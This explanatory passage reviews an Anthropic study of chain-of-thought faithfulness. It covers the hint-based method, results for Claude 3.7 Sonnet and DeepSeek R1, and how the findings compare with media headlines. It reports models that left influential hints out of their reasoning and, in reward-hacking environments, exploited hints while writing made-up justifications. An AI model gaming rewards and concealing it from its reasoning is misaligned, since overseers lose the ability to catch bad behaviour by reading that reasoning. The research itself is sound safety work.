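The cosine example is a single prompt. To find out how often reasoning models fail to mention what influenced their answers, Anthropic's alignment team used a simpler method that does not involve features or activations. Anthropic argued that nothing guarantees that these models' chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it matches the process behind the answer. This matters for safety because developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning.

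In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with one of six kinds of hint to a particular answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* quotes two: a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, and a message that the model has unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer is A. Other hints put the answer in the question's metadata or in code that appeared to grade the response.

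The researchers kept the cases in which adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one. The score is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the researchers corrected for this. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions with four options each, a model switches to the hinted answer 200 times and to one of the other two options 40 times. The hint does not explain those 40 switches, which average 20 per option, so about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted answer are probably random too. That leaves 90% that the hint caused. If the model mentions the hint in 45 of the 200 cases, the raw score is 22.5%, and dividing by 0.9 gives 25%.

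The main results were as follows.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the hint, all types | 25% | 39% |
| Mentioned it, grading-code and unauthorised-access hints | 20% | 29% |
| Average length of faithful reasoning | 1,439 tokens | 4,737 tokens |
| Average length of unfaithful reasoning | 2,064 tokens | 6,003 tokens |

The models' unfaithful reasoning was longer than their faithful reasoning, so they weren't leaving out the hint to be brief. It often included an elaborate case for the hinted answer. Faithfulness scores were also lower on a harder set of questions, which is discouraging because people would most want to check the reasoning on difficult tasks.

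When the team trained Claude further on demanding mathematics and programming problems, its scores on two tests initially rose by 63% and 41% relative to their starting values. The scores then stalled at about 28% and 20%, according to BestHub's *Reasoning Models Do Not Always Reveal Their Thoughts*.

The last experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. The researchers built six training environments that rewarded wrong answers and included hints to those answers. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, according to TechSpot, they made up justifications for the wrong answers.

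This design can measure a rate over many questions, which circuit tracing can't do because it takes a few hours per prompt. But it doesn't examine the model's internal computation, so a changed answer shows that the hint had an effect, but not how. The model might have deliberately left the hint out of its stated reasoning, or the hint might have made one option seem more plausible in a way the model couldn't report. The cosine graph shows what the missing evidence could look like, although it comes from a different model that was not trained to reason at length.

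### Whether Anthropic "just proved" it

If bycloud's "Anthropic Just Proved Reasoning AIs Would Silently Cheat" refers to this study, part of the title is fair. The reward-hacking experiment shows that models can learn to cheat almost every time and almost never mention it. "Silently" is also accurate if it means only that the text omits the cheating.

"Proved" is too strong for reasoning models in general. The main test covered two of them, and *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a commentary on the study, expresses the wish that someone would also test OpenAI's o3. The cheating appeared after the researchers rewarded it in purpose-built environments, so the result does not show how often a model would cheat in ordinary use. The questions were also easy to answer without writing down any reasoning about the hint. It may be harder for a model to leave out a crucial step when it has to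 work through a long plan in text, so Chen and colleagues still consider monitoring useful. They conclude that it can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Another headline about the study, from The Decoder, says that models "hide" their reasoning, which suggests an intention that the experiment did not test. *Reasoning for No Reason* has a more careful subtitle, which says that reasoning traces "may omit key influences".

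The study would give even less support to the other title, about a "terrifying" consequence of adding reasoning. Chen and colleagues also tested non-reasoning models from the same two companies, and the reasoning models acknowledged the hints more often. By this measure, adding reasoning made the explanations more faithful, though still far from reliable.
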